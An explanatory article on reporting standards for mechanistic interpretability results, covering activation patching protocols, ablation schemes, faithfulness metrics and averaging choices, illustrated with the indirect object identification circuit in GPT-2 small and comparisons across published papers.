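# Reporting standards for interpretability results: patching protocols, ablation curves, similarity metrics, random seeds and datasets

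## What interpretability claims say and what a report on them should contain

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Researchers study a trained network's weights and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output) and make claims such as "this part copies the name" or "this pattern of activity stands for refusal". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and says that much of this work is done in the hope that knowing how a model produces its behaviour will help people predict and control that behaviour.

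A researcher's conclusion can depend heavily on the method of measurement. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran common variants of activation patching, the field's standard experiment, on the same models and found that the variants identified different parts as important. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, analysed one model on one task under thousands of combinations of published settings and found that the two most common conclusions contradicted each other about whether the behaviour was in the model's early or late layers. To judge a conclusion, a reader therefore needs to know which settings produced it and how much it changes under other reasonable settings.

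### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next, and a higher logit means a more probable token.

At each position in the text the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as an encoding of the token at that position. Each component of the model takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones, then adds a transformed mix of what those positions hold. MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one position at a time and transform what is already there. For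 layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the summed output of the layer's heads, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the heads have added their part. Traced back to the input, the final stream equals the original encoding plus the output of every head and every MLP. This is why it makes sense to ask what a single component contributed. The contributions are not independent, though, because each one also changes the input of the components after it.

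Researchers often draw the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as heads and MLPs, and whose edges carry one component's output into a later component's input. Since all components share the residual stream, nearly every component has an edge to every later one, so edges far outnumber nodes. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, for a total of 156 components. Mahale counts 32,491 edges among these components and the model's input and output, treating each attention head's query, key and value inputs separately.

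### A running example: indirect object identification

GPT-2 small is much smaller than current models, but researchers still test methods on it because they can compare their results with many earlier ones. Much of that work uses a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) called indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

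Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of them. On a prompt with a difference of 3.56, the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

### Activation patching and ablation

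Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda describe it as three runs, which go as follows on the IOI task.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt about Mary and John, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a matched prompt on which the original answer is no longer right, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to".
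3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component with the value saved from the clean run.

If the model now leans back towards "Mary", that component carries information that matters for the answer. Zhang and Nanda turn the shift into a score:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

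Here $LD$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run. The effect is then 2/8, or 0.25, which means that restoring this one component recovered a quarter of the difference in $LD$ between the two prompts.

The experiment can trace only that difference, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Both prompts above call for a name, so a component that detects that a name should come next will have the same effect in both and will not show up. Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, copying corrupted activations into the clean run. This tests whether the model needs the component to keep the behaviour, rather than whether restoring the component is enough to bring the behaviour back.

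Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with a value meant to carry no information about the task. The ablation scheme determines that value. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, and suggested that later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts had the same sentence templates but three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammar but lost the information about which name occurred twice. Resample ablation takes the value from a run on a different prompt, and is the same operation as activation patching.

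### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a model's components or connections that its discoverers say carries out a task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. In their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this signal to steer attention away from "John", and "name mover heads" copy the remaining name to the output.

They tested the circuit by mean-ablating the heads outside it, leaving the MLPs alone, and checking how much of the task performance survived. The degree to which a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour is its faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the measure as a percentage of the logit difference recovered:

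$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[C(x)_{\text{correct}} - C(x)_{\text{incorrect}}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[M(x)_{\text{correct}} - M(x)_{\text{incorrect}}\right]} \times 100$$

$M(x)$ stands for the full model's logits on prompt $x$, $C(x)$ for the logits when only the circuit is intact, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over prompts. In the IOI case, the average logit difference was 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, a gap of 0.46. Dividing 3.10 by 3.56 gives a faithfulness of 87%.

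A score of 100% means the circuit separates the two names as strongly as the full model does on average. A score above 100% means the circuit separates them more strongly than the model does, which is a mismatch, not a better result. A negative score means the circuit favours the wrong name.

A circuit can be highly faithful and still omit components the model uses. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They then compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller one that left out these backup heads. The smaller circuit was more faithful, coming within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference.

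To catch omissions of this kind, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. The smaller circuit did clearly worse than the 26-head one on randomly chosen sets of heads. But when the researchers searched for damaging sets, the 26-head circuit failed too, with gaps between the circuit and the full model as large as 3.09.

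### Sparse autoencoders

Heads and MLPs are coarse units, and single neurons are often no easier to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each correspond to one concept. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct each activation by combining a few directions from a large learned set.

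An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from that list. In the standard version, which Barez and colleagues set out, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over a large body of text. The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The other term penalises the total size of the numbers in $z$ and so pushes most of them to zero, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one feature. To name a feature, a person or another model reads the passages on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common.

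An attention head is part of the model, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is learned in a second training process with its own settings. Another SAE trained on the same activations may divide them up differently.

### Three kinds of claim

One kind of claim is that a component matters, for example that the name mover heads produce the answer in IOI. Researchers support such a claim by changing the component and showing that the output changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions, which has three levels: observed associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. If activations in some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal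 can be read from that layer, but the layer may play no part in causing it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect under the tested conditions, but not that this is the only refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold on new prompts. For circuits, Joshi and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports only a claim about the effect of the chosen ablation on the prompts evaluated.

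The claim that two models, or two runs, share a mechanism rests on a comparison, usually a score for how alike two circuits or two sets of activations are. A low score can mislead. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a simple copying task, changing only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits contained different edges, but edges found with rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core common to most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Mahale, who varied the analysis settings on IOI, found circuits that differed in function as well as in structure. Overlap between circuits cannot distinguish these two cases. High scores can also mislead, since some metrics give them to unrelated things.

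A researcher who says that an SAE has found a model's "honesty feature" usually means that the feature is real, in the sense that the model itself uses it. The typical evidence is only that the SAE reconstructs the activations well and that a written description predicts when the feature will be active on new text. Joshi and colleagues point out that this establishes one workable description of the activations. It does not rule out other, equally good descriptions or show that the feature affects the output.

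### The five items

A minimum report on an interpretability result would contain the following.

1. Patching protocol: the authors state every choice that defines the patching experiment, including the six that Miller and colleagues list for the intervention itself, together with the inputs and the output metric.
2. Ablation curves: the authors plot how the result changes as they remove more of the model, with a separate curve for each ablation scheme.
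3. Similarity metrics with null baselines: the authors compare circuits, features or representations with at least two metrics, and give beside each score the one that the metric produces when the relation is absent.
4. Replication rate: the authors repeat the work with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights) and report the share of runs in which the finding reappears under a stated matching rule.
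5. Per-dataset agreement: the authors show how far the finding holds on each dataset or family of prompts separately, before they average anything.

The patching protocol and the ablation curves test whether a component matters. Similarity metrics with null baselines test whether two models or runs share a mechanism. The replication rate bears most directly on whether a feature is real, because a feature that vanishes when the SAE is retrained from different random weights is a poor candidate for something the model uses. A feature that reappears could still be an artefact that the training method produces every time. Per-dataset agreement applies to all three claims because each covers some range of inputs.

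In practice, the claims depend on one another. It is hard to claim that two models share a circuit if the circuit in one of them depends on a single ablation scheme, so a claim about a shared mechanism often needs the patching protocol and ablation curves as well. The same applies to a claim that a feature causes a behaviour.

The five items come from separate proposals, and no body is known to have adopted them as a single standard. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write that the field has no widely enforced standards for auditing experiments, and call on researchers to develop guidelines together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) instead proposes that authors who use causal language should state the assumptions behind it. Barez and colleagues also find standard evaluation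 and reporting practices lacking, and offer five dimensions of their own. These overlap with the five items, for instance on agreement across seeds, but they also cover whether people can understand and use an explanation, which none of the five items measures.

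## Fixing and reporting the patching protocol

A faithfulness score depends on the experiment as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this by breaking the intervention into six choices and rescoring published circuits under different combinations. The choice of corrupted prompts, output metric and method of averaging over prompts can also change the score.

### The six choices

1. Granularity: the units into which the researcher divides the model. These can be whole layers, attention heads and MLPs, the separate query, key and value inputs of each head, single neurons or SAE features.
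2. Component type: whether the researcher intervenes on nodes, edges or paths. Replacing a node's output changes the input of every later component, while replacing an edge changes the input of only one. A path is a whole chain from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing all of them is often impractical.
3. Replacement value: zero, random noise, an average or a value from another prompt, each of which deletes different information.
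4. Token positions: whether the researcher intervenes at every position in the prompt or only at some.
5. Direction: whether the researcher runs the clean prompt and destroys information, or runs the corrupted prompt and restores clean values.
6. Set: whether the researcher intervenes on the circuit or on its complement, which is everything outside the circuit.

The component type matters because node patching cannot distinguish some mechanisms. Suppose patching head A changes the answer. A may pass information to head B, which writes the answer, or A may write the answer itself, while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these two arrangements look identical under node patching. A has a direct connection to the output only in the second arrangement, and a researcher can test for that by patching the connection alone.

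Token positions are easy to state for IOI because every prompt follows a template, so "the second John" always means the same thing. Free text needs an explicit rule. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares patching at the tokens of a question with patching at "filler" tokens, an experiment nobody could repeat without knowing which tokens count as filler. For a Gemma model, filler means line breaks and indentation in the response. For a DeepSeek model, it also includes punctuation and the last line break of the prompt.

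### Seven papers, seven protocols

Miller and colleagues classified seven circuit papers by these choices. Vig and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias, Meng and colleagues (2022) studied factual recall, and Wang and colleagues studied IOI. The other four papers are from 2023. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits. Heimersheim and Janiak studied how a model completes docstrings, the comments that describe Python functions. Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small judges which number is greater, and Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied how a model recalls an athlete's sport.

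| Paper | Granularity | Component | Replacement value | Positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean run | All | Restore | Circuit |
| Meng and colleagues | Layers | Node | Clean run | Specific | Restore | Circuit |
| Wang and colleagues | Heads | Node (path for discovery) | Mean | Specific | Ablate | Complement |
| Conmy and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Corrupted run | All | Ablate | Complement |
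| Heimersheim and Janiak | Heads | Node | Clean run | All (specific for discovery) | Restore | Circuit |
| Hanna and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted run | All | Ablate | Complement |
| Nanda and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted run | Specific | Ablate | Complement |

No two rows are the same, but some are close. Hanna and colleagues use the same protocol as Conmy and colleagues except for the component type, and the same protocol as Nanda and colleagues except for the token positions. Other rows have little in common, so a reader cannot compare their scores directly.

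Even specialists can struggle to determine after the fact which protocol an evaluation used. Miller and colleagues describe the docstring evaluation as two different experiments. Their table lists it as restoring the circuit, while their appendix describes it as ablating everything outside the circuit.

### What direction and set test

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the model loses the behaviour without it, and sufficient if the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. Whether an experiment tests necessity or sufficiency depends on both the patching direction and the set of components patched.

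| Prompt | Intervention | Expected result if the circuit is right | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | Performance disappears | Necessity |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | Performance returns | Sufficiency |
| Clean | Ablate the complement | Performance survives | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement | Performance stays absent | Necessity |

Ablating the complement is a stricter test of sufficiency than restoring the circuit in a corrupted run, because it forces the information in the clean prompt to travel through the circuit. The restored activations come from a run in which the whole model was working, so they can include information computed by components outside the circuit.

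Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If a researcher starts from random words and restores only the neuron, the model predicts "Prize" again, because the neuron's saved value already reflects the head's output. If the researcher instead starts from the clean prompt and corrupts one component at a time, the results show that the model needs both.

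When researchers patch components one at a time, both restoring and corrupting can miss components that matter. If component C works only when it gets the right input from both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs the right input from only one of them, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting just one has no effect.

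The backup heads in IOI resemble the case where one input is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which backup components replaced about 70% of a lost contribution. In that case, the original component still shows up in the results but looks much less important than it is.

### How far the IOI score moves

Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% by mean-ablating whole heads outside the circuit, using the token positions that belong to the circuit. In 2024, Miller and colleagues rescored the same circuit in GPT-2 small under other protocols.

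- Edges instead of nodes: the score rose substantially. With edges at the circuit's own token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Resampled instead of mean values: the score fell. The difference was statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.
- All token positions instead of specific ones: the score fell consistently.
- A larger dataset for computing the means: the score rose steadily with the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per sentence template.

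The result for edges is the most awkward for the original claim. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, but they tested it by ablating nodes. Under the protocol that best matches their description, the circuit typically overshoots the full model. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a circuit of edges with edge ablations, and a circuit with specified positions at those positions. They say the other choices often have no clearly correct answer.

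The docstring circuit, found in a four-layer model, was also sensitive. Its scores were low when only the listed token positions stayed intact, which suggests that the circuit also depends significantly on positions its discoverers left out.

Results in newer models are also sensitive to the choice of replacement values. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) takes these values from corrupted prompts. With mean values instead, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper states its convention, uses it in every comparison, and notes that its circuits may not work when all other activity is set to zero.

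### Choosing the corrupted prompts

The corrupted prompt determines which components an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list several options for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where a clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes both the right answer and its place in the sentence. Patching will find components that track either one.
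- "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes the answer but keeps it in first place. Components that track only the place will not show up.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to" removes the repetition, so patching finds components that respond to a name occurring twice.

They recommend small changes for exploring what each component does. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

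Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the model's encoding of the key words, and the other swaps those words for similar ones, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak of importance in the MLPs around layer 16, while with swapped words the peak was barely visible. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, however many neighbouring layers the researchers restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping words gave the sharper peak.

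On IOI in GPT-2 small, the two methods picked out different heads. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, both methods missed important heads in the known circuit. Adding noise detected none of the three name mover heads and one of the two heads that spot a repeated name. Swapping detected one name mover and neither of the repeated-name heads.

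Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens rather than adding noise, because noise may push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. As tentative evidence, they report that noise made one attention head that helps with indirect object identification (IOI) look harmful.

### Choosing the output metric

Both pairs of researchers favour the logit difference. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so its effect on the logits is roughly additive, but its effect on a token's probability depends heavily on the starting probability. A component that raises a token's logit by 2 could take its probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 30% to 76%. A researcher who measures probability could conclude that the component matters far more in the second case, although it raised the logit by the same amount in both.

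Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. With swapped names in IOI, Zhang and Nanda found both of the main heads that do this when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured probability. Accuracy is even cruder, since it registers a component only when patching changes the model's top answer.

The logit difference also has a weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe. On a corrupted prompt the model strongly prefers the wrong name, so any patch that simply damages the model will weaken this preference and look like a partial recovery. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and a patch damages the model so much that it no longer prefers either name. The difference is then 0 and the patching effect is 4/8, or 0.5, so the component appears to restore half of the behaviour when it has restored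 none. To catch this, researchers should also look at the logit or log probability of each name separately.

Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's whole next-token distribution has changed. It captures any deviation from the full model, helpful or harmful, but this includes changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run.

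### Averaging over prompts

Researchers can average first and then divide, or divide first and then average. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging first gives a ratio of means:

$$\frac{(2+2)/2}{(4+1)/2} = \frac{2}{2.5} = 80\%$$

Dividing first gives a mean of ratios:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{4} + \frac{2}{1}\right) = \frac{50\% + 200\%}{2} = 125\%$$

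The same measurements can suggest that a circuit falls short of the model or overshoots it, depending on whether researchers report a ratio of means or a mean of ratios. Wang and colleagues used a ratio of means on IOI, and Miller and colleagues found that a mean of ratios gave substantially higher scores.

Either method is acceptable. A ratio of means gives more weight to prompts on which the model strongly prefers one answer. A mean of ratios weights all prompts equally, but it becomes unstable when the model barely prefers one answer over the other. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

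The baseline matters as well. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, subtract the score that remains when every component is ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. If full ablation left a difference of 0, the IOI values of 3.10 for the circuit and 3.56 for the model would still give a score of 87%. If the replacement values came from prompts with the two names' roles reversed, full ablation would leave a difference of about −3.56, and the same circuit value would give a score of 6.66/7.12, or 94%.

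### Measured and estimated effects

Exact activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is too slow for large models. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of changing an activation $a$ by an amount $\delta$ from the gradient of the metric $m$:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a m \cdot \delta$$

This treats the metric as if it changed in a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, find that most of the error comes from the way later parts of the network respond to the change. They propose a reliability score that divides the largest missing term by the estimate:

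$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

$H$ contains the second derivatives of the metric. A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound. If the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate, and the component's true effect may have the opposite sign. Authors should therefore state which effects they measured and which they only estimated.

### How 2026 papers state their protocols

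Many recent papers do state most of these choices, though often in an appendix. Two from 2026 are clear enough to compare in detail.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Their main units were single MLP neurons, and they counted the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. They set everything outside the circuit to its mean value and measured the logit difference between the singular and plural verb. They chose neurons using 300 prompt pairs and tested them on 40 others. Their score was a ratio of means, with the fully ablated model as the baseline. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness.

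Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied how models grade text on a scale of 1 to 5. They started from a corrupted run and restored the most important edges at exact token positions. Their metric was the model's expected rating, the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. For each prompt pair, they computed the share of the difference between the two ratings that was recovered. They skipped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 0.05 and reported the median share because a few shares were extreme. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference.

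Both teams used gradient-based estimates to choose components and real interventions to score them, and both call the result faithfulness. But Arora and colleagues tested whether the behaviour survives without the rest of the model, while Feldhus and colleagues tested whether it returns when they restore part of the model. In one case, Feldhus and colleagues recovered the full rating by restoring five edges, which they place mostly in the deep layers. This does not show that those edges compute the judgement, because a late edge can carry the results of everything before it, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. Readers can see this limitation only because the paper states the direction of patching. Bayat Makou and colleagues use "faithfulness" for a KL divergence, on which a perfect circuit scores 0 instead of 1.

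In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) copied attention-head activations from prompts with ten worked examples into prompts with one. This raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy on one rule from 17% to 88%. The paper also reports other details that matter: the exact point inside each head where the replacement happens, a formula for the token positions, the number of prompt pairs, and a control using the same number of randomly chosen heads, in which accuracy was 9%.

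Wessel also explains the choice of prompts for the test that identified the heads. An earlier study had kept only prompts on which the model gave the answer at least 90% probability. Smaller models rarely reach that level with few examples, so Wessel instead kept prompts that the model answered correctly. A filter like this limits the result to cases the model already handles, so readers need to know about it.

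### The risk of standardising a poor choice

If every paper used the same protocol, scores would be comparable, but a bad choice in that protocol would affect every score. *MIB* comes closest to a shared standard for circuits. It fixes the tasks, prompt pairs and metrics. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a research competition that used those metrics.

One of these metrics, the integrated circuit-model distance, adds up how far faithfulness is from 1 across circuits of many sizes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the metric gives a method a worse score for correctly finding components with a strong harmful effect, because including them in a circuit lowers its faithfulness. The paper still reports the metric in its appendix for transparency. Mueller and colleagues themselves acknowledge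 that no choice of output metric is perfect.

The objection is a good argument against imposing a single protocol, but not against requiring authors to state the one they used. Lan and colleagues want guidelines that set minimal requirements and stay open to revision, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They cite a precedent from biology, the MIAME convention for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. MIAME sets the minimum researchers must report so that others can interpret and repeat the experiment. A patching standard could work the same way. Authors who dislike a shared benchmark could still report its score next to their own.

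Researchers who disclose their protocol may still have tried several and reported the most flattering one. They can guard against this by fixing the protocol before they see the scores, as Mahale did by registering an analysis plan before the main run. They can also repeat the main experiments with a reasonable alternative protocol. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value, and reruns its main experiments with mean ablation.

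### Fields to fill in

A report should state the following for each patching experiment. The brackets show the entries for Wang and colleagues' score of 87%.

1. Granularity: the units of the model (attention heads).
2. Component type: nodes, edges or paths, and the exact point of intervention (nodes, at the heads' outputs).
3. Replacement value: the ablation scheme and the data behind it, including the number of prompts (means over prompts with three unrelated names, about seven per template).
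4. Token positions: all positions, or the rule that selects them (those specified by the circuit).
5. Direction: ablating a clean run or restoring a corrupted one (ablating a clean run).
6. Set: the circuit, its complement or single components (the complement, leaving the MLPs alone).
7. Inputs: the clean and corrupted prompts, how many there are, and any filter that removed some of them (IOI prompts from 15 templates).
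8. Output metric: the formula and the tokens it compares (the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong name).
9. Averaging: the order of averaging and dividing, the baseline, and the uncertainty across prompts (a ratio of means with no baseline subtracted).
10. Measurement: exact interventions or gradient-based estimates (exact).

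## Plotting results across ablation schemes

Ablation curves show how a result changes with the ablation scheme, which readers can't learn from even a full description of the scheme a paper used. To make them, researchers measure the result at several circuit sizes or intervention strengths and plot a separate line for each scheme.

### What each scheme puts in place of an activation

| Scheme | Replacement value | What it deletes | What it keeps | Distance from usual activations |
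|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything the component carried | Nothing | Often large, because zero is an arbitrary point |
| Mean | The component's average over reference prompts | Whatever varies across those prompts | Whatever is constant across them | Smaller, though perhaps no real prompt produces the average |
| Resample | The component's value from another prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever they share | A real activation, but it may clash with the rest of the run |
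| Noise | The value from a run with random noise added to the token encodings | More as the noise grows | Part of the signal, if the noise is weak | Grows with the noise |
| Optimal | A constant trained to do as little damage as possible | Whatever varies across the prompts | Any constant that helps the model | Unrestricted, since training minimises damage and not distance |

Some differences between schemes come only from the size of the change. Suppose a component outputs 6 on half the prompts and 10 on the other half. Mean ablation always substitutes 8, which moves the output by 2. Resampling substitutes 6 or 10 at random, which moves it by 0 or 4, or by about 2.8 as a root mean square. Zero ablation moves it by 6 or 10, or about 8.2. In general, if $x$ and $x'$ are the component's outputs on two independently drawn prompts and $\bar{x}$ is its mean, then

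$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x' - x\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \bar{x} - x\rVert^2$$

so a resampled value moves the activation about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as the mean does. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, saw the effect in an image classifier. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of 12 blocks, and significantly less in none.

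### Damage from the replacement value itself

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation harms a model. Deletion means that later components lose information about the prompt, and spoofing means that the replacement value gives them misleading information. Under spoofing, later components may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

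A test by Miller and colleagues shows spoofing clearly. Pythia 2.8B, a language model, had to name the sport of a football, baseball or basketball player. When the researchers mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they resampled the whole model, accuracy was 0%, because the replacement values always came from a prompt about a player of another sport. Both ablations removed the original name, but resampling also put a wrong one in its place.

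Li and Janson argue that the importance of a component should reflect deletion alone. They therefore ask how well the model could perform without the component, and replace its output with the best possible constant:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\left(M_a(x), M(x)\right)\right]$$

$M_a(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss measured against the full model's predictions. No formula gives $a^*$, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

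In theory, the optimal constant does the least damage of any replacement chosen without reference to the prompt. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so they cannot do less damage than the best one. A scheme that picks its replacement at random, such as resampling from an unrelated prompt, has an expected loss equal to the average of the losses from the constants it might pick, and that average cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant.

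Li and Janson compared the schemes on single attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. In the table, "counterfactual" means a value from a matched prompt with other names chosen at random. "Resample" means a value from any other IOI prompt.

| Scheme | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this scheme's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
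|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, mean ablation did about three times as much damage as optimal ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of the extra damage to spoofing, because the optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than the mean does. The ranking of components also changed, most of all under zero ablation.

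Optimal ablation has its own bias. Researchers fit the constant to the task's prompts, so it can supply any information those prompts share. On IOI, the constant could signal to later components that a name comes next, and a component that normally provides that signal would look unimportant. Researchers also fit the constant in different ways. Li and Janson minimise the departure from the full model's predictions, whereas Mueller and colleagues minimise the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task data, training for up to 1,000 steps and stopping early if the loss on held-out prompts fails to improve for 150 steps. A report that uses optimal ablation should state the objective and data used to fit the constant.

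### An edge that belongs to one circuit and not another

Whether a component belongs to a circuit can depend on the ablation scheme, even when researchers know exactly how the model works. Miller and colleagues showed this with X-Proportion, a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because it was compiled from a written program, using a tool called Tracr, rather than trained.

At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5. It has two layers with one attention head each, but uses only the MLP in the first layer and the head in the second.

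One edge runs directly from the input to that second-layer head. The model uses only token positions from this edge.

- Under zero ablation, the position information disappears and the model's answers break. The edge belongs to the circuit.
- Under resample ablation, the replacement comes from another input. Position 3 has the same encoding there, so the head receives the information it needed. The edge does not belong to the circuit.

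Mean ablation preserves position information only if the average is taken separately at each position, because pooling over all positions destroys that information.

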